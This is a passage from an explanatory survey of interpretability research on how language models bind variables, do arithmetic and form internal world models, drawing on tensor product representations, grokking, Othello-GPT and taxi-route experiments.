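Changes of the same size in random directions had almost no effect. The labels also worked across tasks. In texts with three pairs, the researchers removed the labels and replaced them with labels from a task about coloured shapes. Accuracy recovered to 71 percent, compared with 88 percent when the labels came from the original task and 33 percent by chance. The model therefore seems to use similar labels for different kinds of content, much as a general rule over variables would require.

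Models don't rely on these labels alone. Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which a model linked the items directly, without separate labels. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten tasks and found that retrieving a pair by its position in the order worked well near the beginning or end of a text but was unreliable in the middle. The models supplemented this method with two others, one that uses the word paired with the answer and one that points directly to the answer. A model that seems to follow one general rule may therefore be combining several methods, whose importance depends on where the words occur.

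### Why adding labels is not always enough

Labels added in this way work because each word has its own position. If a network has to pack a whole sentence into one activation, the labels no longer show which word is the subject and which is the object. Order doesn't affect a sum, so "*cats* plus subject" and "*dogs* plus object" add up to the same total as "*dogs* plus subject" and "*cats* plus object".

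Smolensky's *tensor product representations* solve this by multiplying instead. They treat a sentence as a set of fillers, such as words, each paired with a role. Each filler and each role has its own list of numbers. Multiplying every number in a filler's list by every number in its role's list gives a grid, and the sum of the grids for all the pairs represents the sentence.

Take *cats* as (1, 2) and *dogs* as (3, 1) again, and let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). In the table, each pair of brackets is one row of a grid:

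| Sentence | Subject grid | Object grid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (1, 1), (2, 2) | (3, −3), (1, −1) | (4, −2), (3, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | (3, 3), (1, 1) | (1, −1), (2, −2) | (4, 2), (3, −1) |

The first column of each sum is 4 and 3, the same as when we added the words. The second column differs between the two sums and shows which word has which role. To recover the subject of "cats chase dogs", we multiply the numbers in each row by the numbers for the subject role, add the products and halve the total. The rows give 4 − 2 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4, and halving these gives (1, 2), or *cats*. The same steps give (3, 1), or *dogs*, for the other sentence.

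A trained network is unlikely to arrange its numbers so neatly. McCoy and colleagues therefore allow a further step, which mixes the numbers in the grid and shifts them by constants. The whole formula is

activation ≈ *W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b*

where *f* is a filler, *r* is its role, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, *W* does the mixing and *b* contains the constants. For example, *W* could replace each row with its sum and its difference, and *b* could add 1 to every number. "Cats chase dogs" then becomes (3, 7, 5, 3) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (7, 3, 3, 5). Nobody would guess the roles from these numbers, but a network could easily undo the mixing.

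### Replacing a network's activations with a formula

McCoy and colleagues developed DISCOVER, a method for testing whether a network's activations have this structure. They first choose a set of roles, such as each word's position in the sentence. They then fit the numbers for the fillers and roles, along with *W* and *b*, so that the formula comes as close as possible to the network's activations. Finally, they replace the real activations with the formula's results and let the rest of the network continue. If the network still gives the right output, the formula has captured what the network needs.

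One of their simplest tests used small networks that reverse lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, the networks produced the right output at least 99.98 percent of the time. They did badly when the roles counted only from the left or were the same for every letter. But using the same role for every letter worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task that doesn't depend on the original order. The method therefore doesn't find structure everywhere, and it can fail when researchers choose the wrong roles.

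The researchers then studied seven large language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and GPT-2. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the words of a list or sentence from the model's activation at the full stop that followed. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", this network reconstructed every word correctly from both the real activations and the formula's version of them.

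For more complex sentences, the formula's version gave better results than the real activations. With the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy was 96 percent using the formula and 71 percent using the activations. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has a noisy version of the structure, which the formula cleans up. But the separate network did the reconstruction, so this experiment can't show that the language models themselves use the structure.

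They addressed this with GPT-OSS by replacing its own activations for the input at every layer, and then letting it answer. They used six tasks from four areas:

- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- logic, where the model had to choose a valid conclusion from two premises
- computer code, where it had to predict the result of running a short program
- language, where it had to make a sentence passive, change its tense or turn it into a question.

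The best roles were specific to each task, such as "second letter in the list called *x*" or "adjective describing the object". With these roles, average accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on every task. The formula also worked better when each word's activation included information about all the earlier words, so GPT-OSS seems to represent several linked words in one activation.

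### Moving *clever* from the doctor to the lawyer

Researchers can also use the formula to make precise changes to the network's representation of a sentence. For "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they can subtract the part that represents *clever* as a description of the subject and add the part that represents it as a description of the object. The network should then behave as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

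Edits like this moved adjectives correctly in 98 percent of cases when GPT-OSS had to change a sentence's tense. Moving a whole relative clause, such as "who recommended the astronauts", is harder because its verb may have to change from singular to plural to agree with the new noun, but this worked in 96 percent of cases. Edits that followed the sentence's structure worked much better than edits that followed only the word order, so the model isn't just tracking word positions.

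The edits also showed where the model stores different kinds of information. The researchers could usually replace one word with another by changing only the activation at that word, but moving a word to a new role also required changing the activations of other words.

A network could pass these tests if it had one code for "*scientist* as subject" and an unrelated code for "*scientist* as object". To check this, McCoy and colleagues left out all sentences in which certain words had certain roles, fitted the formula to the rest, and tested it on the missing combinations. If the codes were unrelated, the formula could only match the leftover words to the empty roles at random, so with three missing combinations it would be right at most one time in six. The formula did much better for all seven language models. It also did much better for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic, so the evidence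 that GPT-OSS combines numbers and roles systematically is weaker.

### What a good fit can establish

These results make it hard to argue that language models have only unstructured associations between words. The formula is too restrictive to fit every network, and the edits show that GPT-OSS uses the structure. But a good fit doesn't identify the exact roles. For example, a formula that includes each word's position from both ends can perfectly fit a network that counts only from the left, because the position from the right can be given no weight. Several other proposed ways of combining words and roles are also special cases of the formula, so a good fit doesn't distinguish between them.

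The researchers also supply the formula's roles. It represents *spy* as the subject because a program written by McCoy and colleagues has already analysed the sentence. The fit is evidence about how GPT-OSS represents the result of such an analysis, but not about how it does the analysis. The researchers compare themselves to a biologist who describes a complete feather without studying how feathers grow. It is a more general question whether a match between a network and a simpler description ever proves that the network runs a particular algorithm. The work of Yang and colleagues goes further on this point, because it proposes a sequence of steps and tests each of them.

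A systematic code also doesn't guarantee that a model can handle new combinations. McCoy and colleagues withheld combinations from the formula but not from GPT-OSS, whose training data presumably included *scientist* as a subject many times. In earlier work, networks trained on sentences in which *hedgehog* was only ever the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might develop systematic codes only for combinations that appeared in its training. They give the example of a simple lookup table, in which *king* minus *man* plus *woman* could come out close to *queen* because training had adjusted all four entries. If *queen* had never appeared in training, its entry would be arbitrary, and the sum would no longer come out close to it.

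### From repetition to other kinds of reasoning

The clearest evidence for a complete procedure comes from puzzles about repetition, which suit transformers unusually well. Every attention head compares queries with keys, so the architecture has a built-in way to detect that two words are the same. It also separates the keys used to select information from the values it retrieves, which is a form of indirection. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that both features may help the circuit develop. The network still has to learn to use them, and Li and Webb found in small networks that the training data affects whether this happens.

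A model may need only a few layers to apply such rules. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that a network with only two layers learned to apply abstract templates. Transformers can in principle carry out much more complex procedures. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* presents a programming language for writing symbolic procedures that a transformer can run. But being able to design a procedure for a transformer isn't evidence that training would produce it.

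Yang and colleagues looked for the three stages in two harder tasks. In one, the model had to replace a letter in a string with the one before or after it in the alphabet. In the other, it had to complete a word pair. After *impoverished : poor* and *courageous : brave*, it had to complete *lazy* with a synonym, such as *idle*. After *rich : poor* and *fearful : brave*, it had to complete *energetic* with an opposite, which can also be *idle*. As in the repetition puzzles, the answer is the same but the relation differs.

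The same three stages appeared in both tasks, but not always in the same heads. Individual heads' scores on repetition puzzles and letter strings were moderately to highly correlated. For word pairs, the correlations were lower and sometimes negative, even between synonyms and opposites. Llama3-70B may therefore carry out similar steps in each task with different parts of the network, which would be less general than a single procedure that takes any relation as its input.

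In the last stage of a repetition puzzle, the model can copy the answer from the prompt. But *idle* doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model has to get it from its weights, perhaps by looking up a stored pair. The patching experiments identified heads that carry information about the answer, but not the steps that lead from *energetic* to *idle*.

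## Do language models do arithmetic by one algorithm or many heuristics?

Arithmetic is another task in which the answer usually isn't in the prompt. A model could store every sum it has seen, carry digits as children do at school, or combine rules of thumb such as "two even numbers have an even sum". Researchers have traced how general language models and small networks trained only on arithmetic compute their answers, and their accounts seem to disagree.

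### Adding numbers as angles

The clearest case of a learned algorithm comes from modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock. Seven hours after 9 o'clock it is 4 o'clock. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is an angle of 270 degrees and 7 an angle of 210 degrees. A network can represent an angle by its cosine and sine, and two identities from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the sum:

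cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for 9 o'clock, and −0.87 and −0.5 for 7 o'clock. The cosine of the sum is therefore 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. The angle with these values is 120 degrees, or 4 o'clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours, and found that it added them by rotating around circles. Neighbouring numbers on such a clock are only about 3 degrees apart, which makes them hard to distinguish. The network used five circles at once, which put neighbouring numbers further apart. On these circles, adding 1 moved a number by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps respectively, where each step is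 1/113 of a turn.

To choose an answer, the network scored each candidate *c* by adding the cosines of *a* + *b* − *c* on the five circles. All five cosines are 1 for the right answer. If the circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up would score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues found sines and cosines at these five frequencies throughout the network, and could read the cosine and sine of *a* + *b* from its neurons. They tested their account by removing frequencies from the final scores. Removing any one of the five made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced the network's error by 70 percent, so they had correctly identified which frequencies the network needed and which it didn't.

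### Generalizing long after memorizing

The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed generalization *grokking*.

Because they knew which frequencies the finished network used, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much it relied on them at earlier stages. They found three phases:

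- Up to pass 1,400, the network memorized the training pairs and made no use of the five frequencies.
- From pass 1,400 to 9,400, it gradually built the trigonometric method, while its accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed.
- From pass 9,400 to 14,000, it lost the memorized answers, and its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

The researchers attribute the change to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. The trigonometric method solved the task with smaller weights than memorization did, so weight decay favoured it. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks did not grok.

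The network began to form the algorithm well before its accuracy suddenly jumped. In Li and Webb's networks, by contrast, high accuracy came before the general method.

### Clocks and pizzas

Even on this simple task, training doesn't always produce the same algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method above the Clock and describes an alternative, the Pizza. A network using the Pizza method also places numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 7, 10 + 6 and 3 + 1 all equal 4. From the centre, the midpoints of the first two pairs lie towards 8 o'clock, and the midpoint of the third lies in the opposite direction, towards 2 o'clock. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum fall on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line, or the pair of opposite pizza slices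 around it.

The Pizza algorithm fails when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle. 11 and 5 have the same midpoint as 12 and 6, the centre of the circle, but modulo 12 the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 6. Pairs that are nearly opposite have midpoints close to the centre and are more prone to error. The Clock algorithm doesn't have this weakness, but it requires the network to multiply its inputs together, which attention makes possible. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which are easier for the rest of the network to compute.

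Zhong and colleagues used the Pizza method's weakness to tell the methods apart in networks that added on a clock with 59 hours. In a network with fixed attention, but not in a standard transformer, the score for the right answer depended on how far apart the two inputs were, as the Pizza method predicts. When the researchers left the fixed-attention network only one of its circles, it got 32.8 percent of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4 percent right, while the standard transformer got them all right. Extra circles help the fixed-attention network because numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another, so each circle makes up for some of the others' errors.

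Other networks used neither method, and some ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. Each copy is wrong on some inputs and so fits the definition of a heuristic, but together they can give the right answer almost every time.

### A bag of heuristics

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models add, subtract, multiply and divide. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which each model reads each number as a single token.

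"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" used activation patching to find the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for arithmetic, for example by replacing a component's output on 226 − 68 with its output on 21 + 17. A few attention heads mattered, mainly because they copied the numbers and the operator to the last position. The MLPs in the second half of the model then produced the answer at that position, where a probe could read it only from layer 16 onwards.

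When the researchers replaced all other parts with their average activity, the model kept 96 percent of its support for the correct answer. This figure covers only problems the model had solved, so it doesn't mean the researchers could explain 96 percent of all the model's answers. About 1.5 percent of the neurons in each of the later layers, or roughly 200 per layer, were enough for good performance.

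Nikankin and colleagues then plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers. Many responded to simple patterns:

- a range, such as results between 150 and 180
- a remainder, such as an even first number
- a digit pattern, such as a number with 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place
- two identical numbers.

In division, some neurons also supported small sets of unrelated results. An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one pattern. It counted a match when at least 60 percent of the problems that fit the pattern were among those the neuron responded to or supported most.

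Several patterns together can identify an answer that none of them identifies alone. Suppose one neuron supports results from 150 to 180, another supports results ending in 8, and a third supports results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and of these only 158 has the right remainder. Nikankin and colleagues call this a *bag of heuristics* because each neuron adds some support for the answer, and the order in which they do so doesn't matter.

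To test whether the model uses the patterns, researchers switched off all neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted that type's pattern, and fell less on other problems. For each problem, switching off neurons whose patterns it fitted reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated patterns. The patterns therefore predicted which neurons a problem depended on.

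In a sample of 100 problems, those the model got wrong fitted more heuristics on average than those it got right, so a lack of matching heuristics doesn't seem to explain the errors. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons' total support for the correct answer was slightly lower.

Copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training showed no sign of the change of method seen in grokking. The final set of heuristics built up gradually between steps 23,000 and 143,000, and at each stage the neurons that implement them accounted for most of what the heuristics contributed. Throughout this period, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics matched the problem brought accuracy close to zero. These results don't rule out a different method before step 23,000, when the model was still poor at arithmetic.

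### Trigonometry in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama3.1-8B 98 percent.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" found that the models it tested represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For example, 36 is at the same point as 6, 16 and 26 on the circle of 10, and at the same point as all even numbers on the circle of 2. The paper calls this combination a helix, because a line combined with one circle makes a spiral. Nine values describe a number's position, one for the line and two for each circle.

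To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a problem with a different first number, then replaced the model's activation with the helix for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.2 points. The full original activation raised it by 8.3, and a general statistical summary that, like the helix, used nine numbers raised it by 6.1. A helix fitted to numbers in random order had no such effect.

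"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that GPT-J adds with a version of the Clock algorithm, in which attention heads bring the helices for the two numbers, *a* and *b*, to the last position, layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn this into an answer. The activations at the last position fit a helix for *a* + *b* well. Neurons in the middle layers respond mainly to *a* and *b*, while those in the later layers respond mainly to *a* + *b*.

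This is good evidence that the models represent the sum before they answer. The evidence for how they compute it is weaker, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that applies the trigonometric identities. They also say the Clock could be one of several methods the models use together. The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, although it was by far the most accurate of the three.

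### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a third account after finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two parallel paths to compute 36 + 59. They used a method from *Circuit Tracing* that replaces parts of the model with more interpretable components and traces how these components affect one another.

Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One path estimates the size of the sum, with features for "near 36" and "near 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to a feature that works like an entry in a memorized table, which leads to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. But when asked how it did the sum, Claude described carrying the one.

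Neither path alone is enough to find a sum, but together they could in principle find every sum. If the estimate is always within 4 of the true sum and the last digit is always right, only one number fits both, because different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart.

The table entry for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a list of references, Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Claude therefore uses the same step for written sums and for dates, which memorized answers to familiar sums would not explain.

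### Rival accounts or different levels of detail?

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. A neuron that responds to numbers near one point on the circle of 10 responds to a particular last digit, so Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a digit-pattern heuristic. A neuron that uses the circle of 2 detects even or odd numbers, and one that uses the circle of 100 or the line can detect a range. Similarly, one of Claude's two paths uses something like the line, and the other uses something like the circle of 10.

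Many crude neurons can also compute a smooth function together. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a study of Pizza networks in which neurons jointly approximated a trigonometric function by numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin strips. Someone who examined those neurons individually would see only partial responses.

The accounts conflict over what happens between the inputs and the answer. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the model forms a representation of the sum and then uses it to produce the answer. In the simplest version of the bag of heuristics, each neuron directly supports suitable answers, so the model needs no such representation. But Nikankin and colleagues also found neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers and seem to prepare information for later layers, so their evidence doesn't rule out intermediate steps.

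Nikankin and colleagues studied four operations on numbers up to 300, while Kantamneni and Tegmark focused on adding numbers below 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, and that the helix fit less well than the statistical summary on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5. So the same model could use something close to the Clock for small sums and depend more on separate heuristics for other problems.

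### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

Comparing quantities with units provides another test, because there is an obvious exact method, which is to convert both to the same unit. In June 2026, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models on lengths and masses. They measured how far apart two quantities are by a margin:

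margin = (log *r*₁ − log *r*₂) + (log *s*₁ − log *s*₂)

Here *r* is the numeral and *s* is the size of the unit. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numerals contribute 1.96 and the units −2, so the margin is −0.04, which means the second length is slightly greater.

Qwen3-4B-Base was right every time in a sample of metric comparisons where one length was 10 to 100 times the other, but only 75 to 79 percent of the time when the larger quantity was less than about 1.6 times the smaller. This drop alone doesn't show which method the model uses, since a model that converted units imprecisely would also make more mistakes on close comparisons.

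The researchers therefore compared several explanations. For each, they built a *surrogate*, a simple formula that predicts how strongly the model prefers the first quantity. The table shows how much of the variation in the preferences of Qwen3-4B-Base some of the surrogates explained for metric lengths, in percent:

| Information in the surrogate | All comparisons | Margins up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
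| Which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 82 | 76 |
| Exact differences between the numerals and between the units | 71 | 6 |
| Rough size of each quantity on a common scale | 71 | 3 |
| The margin itself | 69 | 2 |

When two metric lengths in different units are close, the larger unit always has the smaller numeral, so the unit and numeral cues conflict. Imprecise conversion would produce errors in both directions, but the model's preferences followed the cues. More flexible surrogates gave the same result for close comparisons. Across all comparisons, however, one version of the margin predicted the model's preferences better than the cues did, so the cues are most informative where the model tends to fail.

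Sasaki and colleagues also intervened on the activations. They trained a method to find one part of an activation that represents the difference between the numerals and another that represents the difference between the units. They then replaced each part with its counterpart from another question and predicted the new answer. On matched examples, the predictions were right 89 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent when the parts represented the two quantities on a common scale. With randomly chosen parts, the predictions were right half the time, the same as guessing.

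These interventions suggest that the model compares numerals and units separately, but they don't show that it combines the results inexactly. The researchers predicted each new answer using the correct rule, adding the two differences and checking the sign. The evidence for heuristics therefore comes mainly from the surrogates. Sasaki and colleagues say their methods don't identify a unique mechanism, and that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model. When a Qwen3 model trained to reason in writing compared 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted the first length to 45.97 mm and answered correctly.

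### When heuristics cover every case

Sasaki and colleagues define a heuristic as a rule that gives the wrong answer for at least one input. By this definition, the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units are both heuristics, but their sum, the margin, is always right. Whether a set of heuristics amounts to an algorithm therefore depends on how the model combines them, and if the set covers every case, its answers alone can't distinguish it from an algorithm.

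One possible way to distinguish an algorithm from a collection of heuristics is to compare the lengths of their shortest full descriptions. A table of all sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 300 has 90,601 entries. The trigonometric method takes a few lines to describe, and the description stays the same however many numbers the clock has. The bag of heuristics in Llama3-8B seems to lie in between, with about 3,200 neurons important for addition, although each has thousands of weights. If the model needs ever more neurons with their own special cases to cover more numbers, it is closer to a table.

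But a description can be long because researchers have not found the right terms for it. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use almost every frequency, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains that they turn multiplication into addition, as logarithms do. On a clock with 7 hours, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, because 9 and 27 leave remainders of 2 and 6 when divided by 7. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, or 243, which leaves a remainder of 5, the same as 2 × 6 = 12. When the researchers reordered the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies mattered, and the network's method was as easy to read as the Clock.

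Shared intermediate variables are a better guide, because researchers can test them by intervention. If a model forms one representation of the sum and uses it for every later step, replacing that representation should change the answer in the same way whichever two numbers were added. If separate neurons support the answer directly, there is no single representation to replace. Claude's feature for 6 and 9 passes a limited version of this test, since it helps to produce a last digit in both sums and dates. The method can still be an algorithm even though this feature is a memorized table entry, because people who add on paper also remember that 6 + 9 is 15 and follow a procedure for where to use it.

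Errors can also be evidence of which method a model uses. A Pizza network with one circle fails on numbers that are nearly opposite each other on that circle, as expected from its method, and switching off a heuristic in Llama3-8B mainly affects the problems that heuristic applies to. If a model makes no errors, researchers have to cause them by damaging part of it or giving it inputs outside its usual range.

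By these standards, the small network that adds on a 113-hour clock has learned an algorithm, because it applies the same steps to every pair of numbers and researchers have identified the intermediate variables. In language models, there is good evidence for some intermediate variables, such as the last digit of a sum or the sum's position on a helix. But researchers have not yet shown that the models compute them by the same steps for every pair, and the heuristics they have found suggest that the steps often differ.

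## Does accurate prediction mean that a model has learned the system behind the data?

People want models to predict many systems that change over time. In a board game, for example, someone reading a list of past moves has to work out where the pieces are now to tell which moves are legal. A model could do the same, or it could rely on rules of thumb about which moves tend to follow which.

A *world model* is an internal state that tracks the system producing the data and can be used to answer new questions about it. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism could carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and try out actions on it. People disagree about how many questions such a model must help answer. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer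 scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a scale of models proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT. For the solar system, the weakest model is a table of stored answers. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show what would happen if the Sun were 5 percent heavier.

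### Finding a board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so whether a move is legal can depend on colour changes from many turns earlier.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of squares, such as E3, D3, C5, and learned to predict the next one. The training data included neither the rules nor any description of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. The researchers also chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained a copy without any games that began with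 it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02 percent, so memorized move lists can't explain the result.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20 percent of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7 percent wrong, compared with about 25 percent on an untrained network. Mitchell was not yet impressed, because a nonlinear probe might itself have learned to work out the board from a record of the moves (*LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, 2025).

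Editing the activations gave stronger evidence. The researchers adjusted them until the probe's reading of the board changed by one disc, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game could produce. Othello-GPT therefore uses the information that the probe reads.

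*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why linear probes had failed to recover the colours of discs from Othello-GPT's activations. The model represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a probe can recover the colour only by combining ownership with whose turn it is. A linear probe can't do this because it only computes a weighted sum. When the researchers trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, the probes were up to 99.6 percent accurate. The researchers could also change a disc's owner in the model's representation by adding one direction to the activations, after which the predicted moves contained an average of 0.10 errors.

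This largely answers the worry that the probe was computing the board itself instead of reading it from the model. Mitchell writes that the result changed her mind about the evidence, and that she and her collaborators tried to disprove it and failed. But the model does not always need the whole board to find a legal move. From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often had the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board. At that stage of the game, few squares are empty and many of them are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough.

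### How Othello-GPT computes the board

A person would replay the game and update the board after each move. Othello-GPT cannot use one layer per move, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. In 2024 a group of student researchers looked for the method it uses. Mitchell reports that they found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, one neuron responds when the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule does not depend on who owned the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, but together the rules nearly always produce the right board.

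Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, measured how well rules about the board describe the network. They fitted a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board to each neuron. In the sixth of the model's eight layers, the answers predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. When they replaced well-predicted neurons throughout most of the network with the fitted rules, the model still made accurate predictions, but its accuracy fell sharply when they removed those neurons instead.

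They also switched off the neurons that respond to a particular pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.8 percent when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore behave as their rules describe, but in most cases something else in the network kept the move's probability up. Singh and colleagues point to other work that found disc-flipping circuits that do not follow local rules.

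Othello-GPT thus has a real intermediate variable, the board, much as a language model can have one for the last digit of a sum. Many heuristics help compute it, and it is still unknown whether the model also uses a more general procedure. Mitchell adds that a model made of such heuristics could not easily adapt to a 10 × 10 board, although a person who knew the game could.

### Directions through Manhattan

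A model can also predict well without a consistent state. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on routes through Manhattan, based on the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each route listed the start, the destination and the compass direction of every turn. One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third on random routes. Nearly every next turn they predicted was legal, and linear probes could identify the current intersection more than 90 percent of the time.

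Predicting legal moves can be a weak test of whether a model has learned a game. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that gives every column the same probability, regardless of the earlier moves, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions because the columns are rarely full.

The researchers therefore tested whole continuations. Suppose two taxis with the same destination reach the same corner, one by going north and then east, the other by going east and then north. The same routes are now open to both. In the tests, a turn counts as possible if the model gives it a probability above 1 percent. The *compression* test samples continuations that are possible under the model after one history and checks whether they are also possible after the other. A single mismatch counts as a failure.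 The *distinction* test compares two different situations. It takes the continuations that are legal in only the first and measures how many of them are also possible under the model in only the first.

For the last column of the table, the researchers replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one about once every 100 turns. All results are percentages.

| Training routes | Valid routes | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes with detours |
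|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 10 | 20 | 69 |
| Shortest under varying traffic | 96 | 5 | 24 | 52 |
| Random | 99 | 50 | 100 | 99 |

The low distinction scores of the first two models may partly reflect their training, since a model of shortest routes should assign a low probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction. The detours also show a practical problem, because these models often could not recover from one wrong turn, as a driver with a map can.

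Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied. They used a real street whenever it fitted and added a new one only when a route required it. Even the map from the model trained on random routes had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. Correct routes with the same rate of random errors produced a much more accurate map, so occasional slips don't explain these flaws. Yet this model handled detours well, so a model with an inconsistent map can still succeed at some new tasks.

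The compression scores also depend on the 1 percent threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, the random-route model's compression score rose to 99 percent, but its distinction score fell to 11 percent because too many turns now counted as possible.

Othello-GPT, trained on 20 million random games, scored 98 percent on the compression test and 100 percent on the distinction test. A version that Li and colleagues had trained on about 140,000 championship games scored 0 and 27 percent. The random games covered many more positions, but there were also far more of them, so either the variety or the amount of data could explain the difference.

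### What does a model assume when it learns something new?

Othello-GPT and the taxi models continued the kind of sequence they had trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested how a model approaches a new task. A few examples never determine the answers for other inputs, so every learner has to favour some answers over others. This tendency is its *inductive bias*. If a model has learned that a game has a board, it should favour answers that depend on the board.

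Their *inductive bias probe*, which is a test of behaviour and not a classifier trained on activations, works as follows:

1. Choose the state that the model is supposed to have learned, such as the position of the discs.
2. Invent a small task whose answers depend only on that state, for instance by randomly labelling each board 0 or 1.
3. Train a copy of the model on a few examples of the task, and record its answers on new inputs.
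4. Repeat this with many invented tasks, starting from the original model each time.
5. Check whether inputs with the same state consistently get the same answer, and whether inputs with different states often get different ones.

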